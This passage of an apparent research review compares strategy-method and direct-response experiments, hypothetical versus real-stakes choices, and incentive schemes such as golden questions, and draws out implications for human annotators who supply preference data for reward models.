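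This count probably overstates the agreement, because "no difference" means no statistically significant difference and many of the experiments were small. If 50% of people choose an option under one method and 35% under the other, a study with 40 people per method would detect the difference only about 28% of the time.

Six of the 16 studies that found no difference also used the same people for both methods, and those people may have wanted to be consistent. In one, people decided whether to insure their money at each of seven possible levels of wealth. They then learned their actual level and could change their answer, but only two of 63 did. Brandts and Charness point out that people may dislike changing their minds. In a trust game, 12 of 80 people paid a small fee to change a planned repayment. Half raised the repayment and half lowered it, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency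 than an effect of the method.

The clearest pattern in the survey is that people punished more when they made single choices than when they gave full response profiles. All five studies that measured punishment found this, counting refusals of unfair offers as punishment. If neither method led to more punishment, all five would agree in this way by chance one time in 32. The table shows results from four of these studies.

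| What people did | Single choice | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Punished an unfavourable choice that followed a misleading message | 56% | 28% |
| Punished an unfavourable choice that followed an honest message | 27% | 12% |
| Punished a selfish choice when punishment was cheap | 42% | 0% |
| Refused unequal offers in small ultimatum games | 44% | 30% |
| Refused an offer of 3 out of 10 | Almost 90% | About 50% |

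The first two rows come from the same experiment, in which a misleading message roughly doubled the rate of punishment under both methods. Either method would therefore show that deception matters, but the two give very different estimates of how often people punish it. Brandts and Charness know of no case in which an experimental treatment had an effect with profiles but not with single choices. They know of one case in which a treatment had an effect only with single choices, so they suggest that profiles give a cautious test of whether a treatment works.

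Differences were also more common when profiles were short. Four of the 13 comparisons with at most two answers per profile showed a difference, compared with none of the 16 with more answers. This is surprising, because people should find it easier to imagine two situations than twenty. But all four differences were in games about punishment or trust, so the subject may matter more than the number of answers.

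### Fewer mistakes in a large experiment

Roel and Chen (2026), in *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, ran a much larger comparison, with over 8,000 people on Amazon's online work platform MTurk. Participants played two games with neutral wording. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player responds to the first player's decision to cooperate or defect, and the other was an ultimatum game with only two offers, one fair and one unfair.

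Whether second players gave full profiles or single choices didn't seem to affect how often they rewarded cooperation or refused unfair offers, but those who gave profiles were less likely to reward defection or refuse fair offers. Few people would have a reason to do either, so Roel and Chen think the people who gave profiles made fewer mistakes.

A higher noise parameter β could produce this pattern. If the better answer has a reward advantage of 3, people choose the worse one 4.7% of the time with β = 1, but only 1.1% of the time with β = 1.5. If the two answers have equal rewards, people choose each half the time at any β. Profiles could therefore reduce mistakes on easy questions without changing the results on evenly divided ones. But people who see the fair and unfair offers together may also feel they should treat them differently, which would have a similar effect.

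The experiment had four groups because the researchers also varied what people believed about the first player. According to their registered plan, Chen and Roel (2019), in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, some participants would see results from earlier experiments in which most first players were selfish, and others would see results in which most were not. The plan gives two opposite predictions for people who fill in profiles:

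- **People may struggle to consider each situation separately.** Those who expect a selfish first player would then be less likely to reward cooperation, because their low expectations affect all their answers.
- **People may use unlikely situations to show what they stand for.** Those who expect a selfish first player would then be more likely to reward cooperation, much as the responder in the 3-cent example refused an offer she thought unlikely.

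Roel and Chen's abstract gives results for the two methods but not for the beliefs, so it doesn't favour either prediction.

### Experiments with larger differences

Chen and Schonger (2025), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, report much larger differences. (This is Daniel Chen, not Roel's co-author Zhuoqiong Chen.) They began with an online ultimatum game in which pairs of people divided 50 cents. The proposers didn't know which method the responders would use, so the method couldn't affect their offers.

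Among responders who made single choices, 92% accepted, compared with 71% of those who gave full profiles. These published averages correspond to 33 of 36 people and 30 of 42. Each responder counts once, which makes the comparison easy to interpret, but with only 78 responders, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 37 percentage points.

Chen and Schonger write that using single choices had the same effect as raising the offer by 17 cents, or 34% of the money, but their estimates imply about 14 cents, or 29%. After adjusting for the size of the offer, they estimate that single choices raised acceptance by 22.3 points and that each additional cent raised it by 1.55 points (22.3/1.55 ≈ 14).

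Chen and Schonger then ran a laboratory version with 418 people and 1 euro per pair. Responders either made a single choice, answered for all 11 possible offers, or named the lowest offer they would accept. For half of the groups, the instructions replaced "proposer" and "responder" with "dictator" and "subject" to provoke stronger emotions. After adjusting for the size of the offer, they found that acceptance was 18 percentage points higher with single choices than with the two kinds of profile. With the emotive wording, the difference was 27 points.

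These figures are less reliable than they look, partly because each profile adds 11 related answers to the data and a single choice adds one. The analysis also has 3,156 observations, but 209 responders with 11 answers each could supply at most 2,299. Chen and Schonger don't explain the excess, but the published figures fit if the data contain every pair twice. For example, 71 single choices and 137 profiles give 71 + 137 × 11 = 1,578 observations, exactly half the total.

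If so, the standard errors should be about 41% larger. The 9-point effect of the emotive wording, which was already significant only at the 10% level, could then easily be chance. The averages imply that with single choices, 28 of 34 people accepted under neutral wording and 33 of 37 under emotive wording. If two or three more people in the second group had refused, the acceptance rates would have been about the same.

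The adjustment for the size of the offer is a bigger problem. It assumes that acceptance rises in a straight line from the lowest offer to the highest, while most real offers are 40 or 50 cents. Suppose everyone accepts 40 cents or more and refuses anything less, whichever method they use. A straight line fitted to their profiles predicts that 51% will accept 40 cents and 64% will accept 50 cents, but everyone accepts both amounts. The analysis would therefore show that single choices raise acceptance by 36 to 49 percentage points, even though the method has no effect.

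Comparing answers to the same offer avoids this problem. When Chen and Schonger looked only at offers of 40 cents and counted each pair once, everyone who made a single choice accepted, but significantly fewer of those who gave full profiles did. This supports their claim that the methods differ, but not the estimates of 18 and 27 points.

### Trust, punishment and earlier ultimatum games

Chen and Schonger also tested a trust game online, with 94 people. The first player could send money to the second, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Second players returned $1.85 for every dollar sent with single choices, compared with $0.66 with profiles. There were only 47 second players across both methods, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. Two trust games in Brandts and Charness's survey gave conflicting results. In one, people returned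 an average of 12.6 units with single choices and 7.4 with profiles. In the other, they returned 29.6% of the money with single choices and 30.8% with profiles.

The last experiment was a prisoner's dilemma with 585 people in groups of three. Each player started with 100 points and could put 20 of them into a shared project, which gave every player 0.6 points for each point contributed. Players could then deduct up to 21 points from each of the other two, losing one point themselves for each point they deducted.

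With neutral wording, people who gave profiles deducted 1.1 points more on average than those who made single choices. Some of this difference arose because profiles include rare situations in which several players fail to contribute, and adjusting for what the other players had done reduced it to 0.9 points. But in a similar three-player game in the survey, contributors punished non-contributors almost twice as heavily with single choices as with profiles.

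Chen and Schonger changed the wording in this game too, calling the group a "team" and using a red background instead of a purple one. Among people who deducted anything, this reduced the difference between the methods from 5.9 points to 1.0. In the ultimatum game, the emotive wording had increased it. Small changes in presentation may matter, as Chen and Schonger argue, but these results don't let us predict which way they will change the answers.

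Chen and Schonger also combined the results of earlier ultimatum games. Acceptance was about 20 percentage points higher in experiments with single choices than in those with full profiles, or 10 points when larger experiments received more weight. However, only six of the experiments with profiles reported an acceptance rate. Chen and Schonger also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen, which covered 66 studies and found that profiles reduced acceptance by 13%. These analyses mostly compare different experiments, so differences in countries, stakes and instructions could account for part of the gap.

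### Shortened profiles

Another possible cause is that most ultimatum experiments with profiles ask only for a threshold. Twelve of the 16 in Chen and Schonger's meta-analysis did so. In their own laboratory experiment, people accepted about 4 percentage points fewer offers when they named a threshold than when they answered for every offer.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* that shortening a response profile can matter more than using one. In a centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. The player who stops gets the larger share of the money, and that share grows each time someone continues. In this experiment, each player had up to three turns.

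The same people played six versions of the game with each of three methods:

- With single choices, they decided whether to stop only when their turn came.
- With full profiles, they decided in advance for all three turns.
- With shortened profiles, they picked one of four plans: stop at the first, second or third turn, or never stop.

Standard game theory predicts that the first player will stop immediately under all three methods. In practice, games lasted longer with shortened profiles. Results from full profiles and single choices did not differ significantly in five of the six versions.

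Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens because players expect some of their opponents to choose at random. Someone who decides at random whether to stop has a 50% chance of stopping at the first turn, while someone who picks one of four plans at random has only a 25% chance. If opponents who choose at random are likely to keep going, it makes sense for other players to wait for a larger payoff too.

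### Why the results conflict

The survey found more refusals and punishment with single choices than with full response profiles, while Chen and Schonger found less of both. The table shows how the results for ultimatum games depend on the offer.

| Experiment | Offer | Single choices compared with profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Oxoby and McLeish, in the survey | 1 to 3 out of 10 | Many more refusals |
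| Roel and Chen | Unfair | No clear difference |
| Roel and Chen | Fair | More refusals |
| Chen and Schonger, laboratory | 40 out of 100 | Fewer refusals |

Two reactions may explain most of the results in the table. A very low offer may make people angry only when they receive it, so they refuse it more often when making a single choice. An offer of 40 cents may seem reasonable on its own but stingy when the same list includes 50 cents, so they refuse it more often when completing a full profile. In Roel and Chen's game, the only alternative to the fair offer was a worse one, so the comparison couldn't make the fair offer look stingy. This explanation was devised to fit these results, and it doesn't explain why the two three-player games gave opposite results for punishment.

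Chance probably explains some of the conflict too. Chen and Schonger's ultimatum experiments had about 36 and 71 responders who made single choices, so their estimates are much less precise than Roel and Chen's. Brandts and Charness also warn that a study designed to look for a difference between the methods may be easier to publish if it finds one.

Results conflict less for games in which people contribute to a common fund. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, the same people filled in a table of contributions and made ordinary contributions over ten rounds. The average contributions were almost identical, and most people's actual contributions were within two tokens of their stated plan in at least seven rounds. They later examined the method again with Simone Quercia in *The Behavioral Validity of the Strategy Method in Public Good Experiments* (2012), which Chen and Schonger cite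 when describing how widely researchers rely on profiles to predict behaviour.

Roel and Chen's experiment is the best guide to simple questions with neutral wording. For these, full response profiles seem to give similar answers to single choices, with fewer mistakes. For questions about punishment or trust, the two methods can give substantially different rates, and a researcher cannot assume which method's rate will be higher.

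### What this means for annotators

The results about punishment probably matter least for reward models. In these games, players who are cheated out of real money can retaliate, but an annotator comparing two chatbot replies has usually not been wronged. An exception might be judging how a chatbot should respond to abuse, since annotators who read an actual insult may want a harsher reply than those who set a rule in advance.

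The effects of seeing several situations together are more likely to carry over. In the painkiller example, seeing the child, the nurse and the unknown user together could help the annotator notice that a reply with exact doses is unsuitable for a child. It could also lead the annotator to give different answers only because the question seems to call for them.

A developer could look for both effects by including some questions with an obviously wrong answer. If annotators make fewer errors on these questions when using profiles but answer the other questions the same way, the profiles are probably reducing noise. If their answers to contested questions also shift, the profiles may be changing what the reward model learns. In that case, the data might still correctly show that people want more caution for children than for nurses, but not how much more.

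Thresholds need particular care because they can make random answers look sensible. If a careless responder in the 10-dollar ultimatum game picks one of the 12 possible thresholds at random, they will accept an offer of 3 dollars 33% of the time and an offer of 8 dollars 75% of the time, as if they preferred larger offers. If they answered at random for each offer separately, both figures would be 50%, and the carelessness would be easy to notice. The same problem could arise if a developer asked annotators how risky a request must be before a chatbot should refuse it.

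Chen and Schonger recommend running a pilot study with both methods before relying on profiles, but a small pilot could easily miss an important difference. A developer would need about 390 annotators for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points on one question where answers are evenly divided.

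## How far do hypothetical answers depart from choices with real stakes?

People usually say they would pay more for something than they actually pay. Estimates of the average overstatement range from about a fifth to double or more. When people choose between everyday products, though, stakes sometimes make little difference, and in moral choices hypothetical answers can predict behaviour poorly. A reward model learns from differences between options, so the lack of stakes matters most when it favours some options over others.

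Economists call the gap hypothetical bias, and for money they often measure it as a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average hypothetical value of a good}}{\text{average actual value of the same good}}$$

If people say they would pay an average of $13.50 for a mug but pay only $10 when the purchase is real, the ratio of hypothetical to actual value is 1.35. A value counts as actual if the person may have to pay it, even if the experimenter carries out only one of several answers, as in the strategy method.

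### How much people overstate what they would pay

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 ratios of hypothetical to real values from 28 studies. The median ratio was 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to 2.60. The ten largest averaged 10.3, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. Economists often say that people overstate values by a factor of two or three, which is close to the mean but well above the median.

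Murphy and colleagues started with 59 studies and kept those that measured hypothetical and real values in money and with the same form of question, so that differences in the question's form could not account for the gap. Some studies supplied many ratios, and one supplied 17. When the researchers averaged similar results within each study, the median ratio rose to 1.50 and the mean to 3.26.

They also concluded that the bias grows with the amount people state. Their text reports almost no bias at a stated value of $10 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50, but their published equation gives ratios of about 2.0 and 2.7 for these amounts. Some of the growth may be an artefact, because the stated amount is the numerator of the ratio. If two goods are really worth $10 each and people happen to overstate only one of them, that good will have both the higher stated value and the higher ratio.

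Later reviews cover more studies. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found that hypothetical answers overstated willingness to pay by 21% on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* estimates that hypothetical values are twice the real ones in contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people to put a price on goods that often have no market, such as a clean lake.

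| Review | Data | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 ratios | 35% (median), 160% (mean) |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 effect sizes | 21% (average) |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 87 studies, 462 observations | About 100% |

The type of good may explain some of the difference. People regularly buy consumer goods and know their prices, but few have paid for public goods such as a clean lake. The averaging method also matters. Schmidt and Bijmolt used the response ratio, which analysts usually average on a logarithmic scale to limit the influence of extreme values. On that scale, the five ratios in the example average 1.81 instead of 2.61. Because results vary so much, researchers cannot correct a new survey by dividing its answers by a standard number.

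### Does the form of the question change the gap?

Murphy and colleagues found less hypothetical bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount or bid in an auction. Their choice-based category includes yes-or-no questions about a price, votes on a proposal, lists of amounts to pick from and choices between products with several features. In their main model, for the same hypothetical value, the actual value was about 66% higher when the question was choice-based. This would lower a hypothetical-to-actual ratio from 2 to 1.2. Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* and also found less bias in experiments where people choose between products or policies.

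Schmidt and Bijmolt compared direct methods, which ask people what they would pay, with indirect methods, which infer it from how people choose between or judge products at different prices. Marketing researchers had generally assumed that indirect methods were more accurate, but Schmidt and Bijmolt seem to have found that indirect methods overstated what people would actually pay by more than direct methods did.

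The two reviews group the questions differently. Murphy and colleagues count a list of amounts to pick from as choice-based, although it is a direct question about what a person would pay. They also compared each hypothetical question with a paid version of the same question. Schmidt and Bijmolt compared each method with what consumers really pay, so if the paid measure took a different form, the gap also includes the effect of that form. Their review covers only consumer goods. Neither review randomly assigned people to different forms of question, so other differences between the studies could have produced either result. The reviews also reach opposite conclusions on a simpler point, whether the gap is larger when the same people give both the hypothetical and the paid answers.

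Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report that hypothetical choices often give realistic trade-offs between a product's features, but are less reliable for total willingness to pay and market shares. The choice formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that yogurt A has a reward of 1, yogurt B and buying nothing each have a reward of 0, and each dollar spent lowers the reward by 0.5. A is then worth $2 and B is worth nothing. If the reward for buying either yogurt rises by 1 when the money isn't real, A appears to be worth $4 and B $2. People seem much keener to buy yogurt, but A is still worth $2 more than B, and at equal prices they still choose A over B 73% of the time.

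A comparison with real votes suggests that surveys can give good estimates of how much each characteristic of an option affects people's choices. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and voters received a short description of each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, gave similar descriptions of invented applicants to a sample of people from the same population. They compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, changed support in the survey and in the referendums.

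The survey forms included short written descriptions and tables of characteristics, with one applicant or two at a time. Hainmueller and colleagues found that a table with two applicants side by side was the most accurate form. On average, its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. This is encouraging for reward models, because annotators also compare two options side by side. But the survey respondents had the same facts as the voters, in a short list, and a chatbot's replies are harder to take in. The errors for some characteristics could also be larger than the average.

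### Where stakes seem to matter little

Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, tested whether paid answers about snacks predict people's choices better than unpaid ones. They randomly assigned people to one of three tasks:

- Some rated how much they would like each snack from 0 to 4, and nothing depended on the ratings.
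- Some gave the same ratings, but might receive the higher-rated of two randomly drawn snacks.
- Some stated the most they would pay for each snack, up to $4. The experimenter might then draw a snack and a price at random, and they would buy the snack if the price was no higher than their stated amount.

Everyone then made 200 or 300 choices between pairs of snacks, knowing they might receive one of the snacks they chose. The table shows how often they chose the snack they had given the higher value.

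| Task | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rating | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Rating with a possible snack | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Willingness to pay, with real money | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The unpaid ratings predicted choices better than the paid willingness-to-pay answers, although the difference was small online. These two measures differ in both the stakes and the question, so the result doesn't show that payment makes answers worse. Comparing paid with unpaid ratings is the best test of stakes, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Given the margins of error, paying for ratings could have improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points in either experiment.

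The scale is probably a better explanation for why willingness to pay performed poorly. In the laboratory, people's stated amounts averaged $1.09 and varied much less between snacks than the ratings did. Small, random errors can easily reverse the order of two snacks worth $1.00 and $1.10. When Hascher and colleagues left out pairs with values less than 0.5 apart, the laboratory figures were 84.9%, 83.9% and 82.4%, in the order of the table.

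Snacks are an easy case for hypothetical answers. People know what they like, have little reason to lie, and in this study expected to make real choices soon afterwards. The test also measures only whether people put snacks in the right order, so the predictions would have been just as accurate if everyone had rated every snack a point too high.

Experiments on risk and patience have similar results, at least for small sums. In a typical test, people choose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier gamble, or between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) summarises several recent comparisons of paid and unpaid versions. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues found nearly the same number of safe choices in both, using a statistical test designed to show that a difference is small.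 Most of the other comparisons, including a review of experiments on patience, only failed to find a significant difference, which is weaker evidence that the two versions give similar results.

Real stakes matter more when the sums are larger. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more cautious as the real payments increased. Unpaid answers may therefore be a good guide to real choices when the gamble is small, but they are not when it is large. An older review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth includes 36 comparisons of unpaid and paid conditions across many kinds of task. In 26 of them, the lack of stakes changed the typical result for at least one outcome.

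### Money against another person's pain

Annotators often judge how a chatbot should treat people, which is more like making a moral choice than buying a snack. In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave participants £20, which they could keep or give up to spare another person painful electric shocks. The participants saw the shocks on what they believed was live video. Most people who only read about such a situation said they would not let someone suffer for money, but nearly everyone who faced it kept some of the money.

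In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more and more detail about the hypothetical situation, such as how much money they stood to gain. With more detail, people's hypothetical answers moved closer to what people did in the real situation. Some of the gap between hypothetical and real choices could come from missing information, because a short description may leave people to imagine a situation in which their own gain hardly matters.

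Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested a real version of the trolley problem in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants stood in front of two cages and learned that five mice in one of them would soon receive an electric shock. They could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage instead. The shock was fake, but they didn't know this. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who only imagined the situation said they would.

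The participants with real mice had also answered a set of traditional trolley problems, and these answers did not predict who would press the button. Even if 80% of people press a button in both a real and a hypothetical version, each person's two answers could be unrelated. In that case, the two answers would still match for 68% of people by chance. A developer who wants a separate reward model for each person would need to know how well hypothetical answers predict individual behaviour.

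Whether a reward model should learn from real choices may depend on what the model is for. Someone who says it is wrong to take money for another person's pain, and then takes it, may still believe it is wrong. A developer who wants a chatbot to give advice that people endorse might prefer the hypothetical answer, while one who wants to predict what people will do needs the real one. The mouse experiment is different because the participants had nothing to gain financially, and the real choice may simply have focused their attention on the harm they could prevent.

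### Why hypothetical answers differ

Researchers have proposed several causes, but Haghani and colleagues note that there is no agreement on which matter most. The table lists four. The examples about annotators are guesses by analogy, since the research is mostly about products and public policy.

| Possible cause | Example from surveys | Possible example from annotation |
|---|---|---|
| The answer costs nothing | People say they would buy a product without considering their budget | An annotator picks a thorough reply that they would never take the time to read |
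| People want to look good | People overstate how much they would pay to protect a forest | An annotator picks the reply that urges more exercise, but would rather use the other one |
| The situation is unfamiliar | People have to value a self-driving car before they have ridden in one | A healthy annotator judges replies to a seriously ill patient |
| People think their answer has influence | Drivers avoid toll roads in a survey because they don't want tolls | An annotator favours strict replies to make the chatbot stricter |

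The last cause can push answers in either direction. Someone who expects a company to set a price from a survey has a reason to understate what they would pay. Someone who wants a public park and expects others to pay for it has a reason to overstate what they would pay. But people who believe a survey will affect a decision may also take it more seriously, and some researchers tell them it will, to reduce the bias. Annotators know their answers will help to train an AI system, so they may feel they have influence even though they bear none of the costs.

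Stakes may affect the noise in people's answers as well as the average. Economists often assume that people choose more carefully when money is involved, which corresponds to a larger β. Vernon Smith and James Walker reviewed 31 studies and found that real stakes brought results closer to theoretical predictions in nearly all of them. As evidence against the assumption, Fitzgerald cites a yogurt experiment in which purchase decisions varied less when they were hypothetical. However, the variation in yes-or-no answers depends on the share of people who say yes. If that share rises from 70% to 90%, the standard deviation falls from 0.46 to 0.30, even if people choose no more carefully. In the yogurt experiment, purchases were 18 percentage points higher when they were hypothetical, which could explain most of the drop in variation.

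### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy in surveys where people choose between options is a "cheap talk" script. Before the questions, the researcher explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay, suggests why, and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. In other surveys, people rate how certain they are after each answer, and the researcher adjusts the uncertain ones, for instance by counting an uncertain "yes" as a "no". In one study of donations, hypothetical donations exceeded real ones overall, but the difference was not significant among people who were very sure of their answer.

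Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that measured hypothetical bias both with and without a remedy. The median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.66 without the remedy and 1.18 with it. The bias fell in all nine studies, but it was unusually large before the remedy, so the same remedies would probably achieve less in a typical survey. Penn and Hu found that cheap talk, questions about certainty and telling people that their answers have consequences were each associated with less bias.

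Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of ten kinds of remedy for hypothetical bias in surveys where people choose between options. They consider the remedies effective overall, but only about half the tests compared the answers with more realistic choices. In the rest, researchers checked whether the remedy changed the answers, usually by lowering the amount people were willing to pay, and assumed that the change made the answers more accurate. A remedy that made everyone understate what they would pay would pass such a test.

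Where researchers had a more realistic comparison, the results were mixed. In one study of food choices, cheap talk reduced the bias without removing it. In another, which used real choices between apples, most of the reductions were not statistically significant. Repeatedly reminding people that they could choose to buy nothing worked well in a study of new food products. In several health surveys, people who had extra time to think said they would pay less, by up to about 40%. But in a study of payments to encourage better hygiene, people with more time gave answers further from what happened in practice.

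Making people swear to answer honestly had promising results in auctions, but it didn't change the estimated values in three of four studies in which people chose between options. That would make sense if people are sincerely wrong about what they would do, which is especially likely in unfamiliar situations.

Some of these remedies would do little for annotators who compare two replies. Reminding hypothetical buyers that they can buy nothing helps because they say yes too often, but an annotator usually has to pick one of the replies. Discounting uncertain answers would mostly remove comparisons between replies of similar quality, and would not correct an annotator who confidently picks the reply that makes them look good. Giving annotators more detail about the user and what they need may help more, judging by the second electric shock experiment.

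### A small average gap can hide a large bias

Most tests of hypothetical bias compare the average answer with and without real stakes. Fitzgerald argues that this is the wrong comparison for researchers who want to know how much a change affects people's answers. In the invented example below, the change is adding a sustainability label to a food product, and the researchers want to know how much more people will pay for it.

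| Condition | Without the label | With the label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real money | $2.00 | $2.20 | $0.20 |
| Hypothetical, case 1 | $1.80 | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| Hypothetical, case 2 | $3.00 | $3.20 | $0.20 |

In case 1, the average answer is $2.10 with or without stakes, so a standard test would find no hypothetical bias, even though the hypothetical answers make the label appear to be worth three times its real value. In case 2, people overstate both values by a dollar, but the estimated effect of the label is correct.

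In Fitzgerald's model, D is 1 for a product with the label and 0 for one without it, and S is 1 for a hypothetical question and 0 for a real one. The expected answer is

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 D S$$

Here β₁ is the true effect of the label, β₂ is how much hypothetical stakes change the value of the product without a label, and β₃ is how much they change the effect of the label. These are unrelated to the noise parameter. If half of the people see the label, the average gap is β₂ + β₃/2. In case 1, β₂ is −$0.20 and β₃ is $0.40, so the average gap is zero even though the label's effect is biased by $0.40. β₂ and β₃ cannot be separated in an experiment that varies only the stakes.

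The same reasoning applies to a reward model. Suppose that a hypothetical question adds a bias b to the reward of each reply. The difference between two replies, which is all that a choice depends on, becomes

$$r_{\text{hyp}}(A) - r_{\text{hyp}}(B) = \big[r(A) - r(B)\big] + \big[b(A) - b(B)\big]$$

If annotators overrate both replies equally, the bias cancels out. The large ratios for willingness to pay are therefore less worrying for reward models than they first appear. But suppose A is a worthy reply and B a more useful one, and people with a real problem would choose A only 38% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of −0.5. If the wish to look good adds 1 to A's reward and nothing to B's, annotators will choose A 62% of the time, and the reward model will learn the wrong order.

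Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else. The table shows the estimates from a 2024 working-paper version of the study, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task | What else the researchers varied | Average gap | Change in the other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide 5 euros with another person | Whose envelope the money started in | 9.3 points (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
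| Decide whether to buy yogurt | Whether people shopped in virtual reality | 18.2 points (4.0) | 4.9 points (8) |
| Estimate a quantity from 0 to 100 | An arbitrary number shown beforehand | 6.0 points (2.3) | 0.02 points per unit of that number (0.07) |

In the first experiment, people gave away more of the money when it wasn't real, but the effect of the starting envelope changed in the opposite direction. In the other two experiments, the average gap between hypothetical and real choices was clearly above zero, but the difference in the experimental effect was not. The average gap was therefore a poor guide to how much hypothetical stakes biased the effect, as Fitzgerald argues.

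However, none of the three changes in the last column differs significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. For yogurt, the effect of virtual reality could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points lower to 21 points higher with hypothetical stakes. In the third experiment, people always answered the unpaid question first, so practice or tiredness could have caused the gap. Fitzgerald acknowledges that the experiment's two figures also have different units. The re-analyses don't establish that hypothetical stakes often distort effects, so the main support for Fitzgerald's argument is the algebra.

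The Swiss comparison is useful because Hainmueller and colleagues measured effects instead of averages, and the best survey form came close to the real votes. But Fitzgerald warns that a result for one effect doesn't apply to others. For example, hypothetical choices might accurately show how much people value correct facts in a reply but exaggerate how much they value polite criticism over flattery.

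A developer could test this with people who bring their own questions to a chatbot. Some would choose between two replies and have to use the one they picked, while others would judge the same pairs without using either. The developer could then check whether a quality such as flattery affects the two groups' choices differently. If choices are evenly divided, the developer would need about 3,100 people making one choice each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in one quality's effect. That is four times as many as for an average gap of the same size between the groups. Varying several qualities at once, as in the Swiss surveys, would let the developer test them all with the same people's answers.

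## Can annotators be paid in a way that makes their answers truthful?

Economists use real stakes to reduce hypothetical bias, but an annotator's pay is a different kind of stake because she doesn't have to use the reply she picks. An hourly wage is the same whichever one she chooses. A bonus for accuracy rewards her for matching the answer that the company counts as accurate, so if she likes a blunt reply but thinks the company favours a polite one, she can expect to earn more by picking the polite one.

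### What an annotator is supposed to report

Whether picking the polite reply is dishonest depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide evidence about some question, or have authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. The evidence can be about a fact or about what the public thinks, and these need different checks.

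| Role | What a truthful answer reports | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Designers' own answers, or agreement between annotators |
| Evidence about a fact | What the annotator believes is true | Agreement between annotators |
| Evidence about public opinion | The annotator's own view, or their sense of what the public thinks | Neither |
| Authority | What the annotator thinks the system should do | Neither |

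Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if annotators stand in for the developers, but it would exclude people for their views if annotators were supposed to represent the public. Coyne reads Anthropic's early data collection as an example of the evidence model, because annotators could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

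Annotators may not know which role they are meant to take. InstructGPT's instructions told them to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. For example, annotators could judge in one question whether a reply follows company policy and in another whether it is offensive.

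### Paying for care

Even when the role is clear, careful reading takes effort that the company cannot see. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The company (the principal) offers a contract, and the annotator (the agent) then decides how much care to take. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes a contract with a base payment and a bonus, which the annotator gets only if a sample of her answers passes a test. In one version of the model, she reads a share θ of the comparisons carefully and guesses the rest. If careful annotators give the expected answer with probability p, she gives it with probability

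$$\theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

The sample usually consists of golden questions, which are comparisons with a known answer mixed in with the ordinary ones. Suppose the company includes 20 and pays the bonus for at least 15 correct answers. The chance of passing is

$$P(\text{bonus}) = \sum_{j=15}^{20} \binom{20}{j} q^j (1-q)^{20-j}$$

where q is the probability of getting one golden question right. The table assumes that a careful annotator is right 85% of the time.

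| How the annotator works | Correct on average | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 50% | 2% |
| Guesses a fifth of the answers | 78% | 73% |
| Guesses a tenth of the answers | 81.5% | 85% |
| Reads everything carefully | 85% | 93% |

The test separates guessing from careful work well, although a careful annotator loses the bonus about one time in 15. Whether the test makes her work carefully depends on the size of the bonus. If careful reading takes $12 worth of her time over the whole job, a bonus above $13.16 makes full care more profitable than guessing every answer. But with a bonus of $14, guessing a tenth of the answers is slightly more profitable than full care, because it saves $1.20 of effort and lowers the expected bonus by only $1.15. The company would have to offer nearly $19 to make full care her best option.

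To solve this by adding golden questions, the company also has to raise the pass mark. With 200 golden questions and the same 75% pass mark, an annotator who guesses a tenth of the answers passes about 99% of the time, so she can guess more and still be likely to pass. If annotators' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. Because they adjust to the test, the company's loss from not seeing their effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 20 golden questions to 80 would cut that loss by a little over half, if the formula held exactly.

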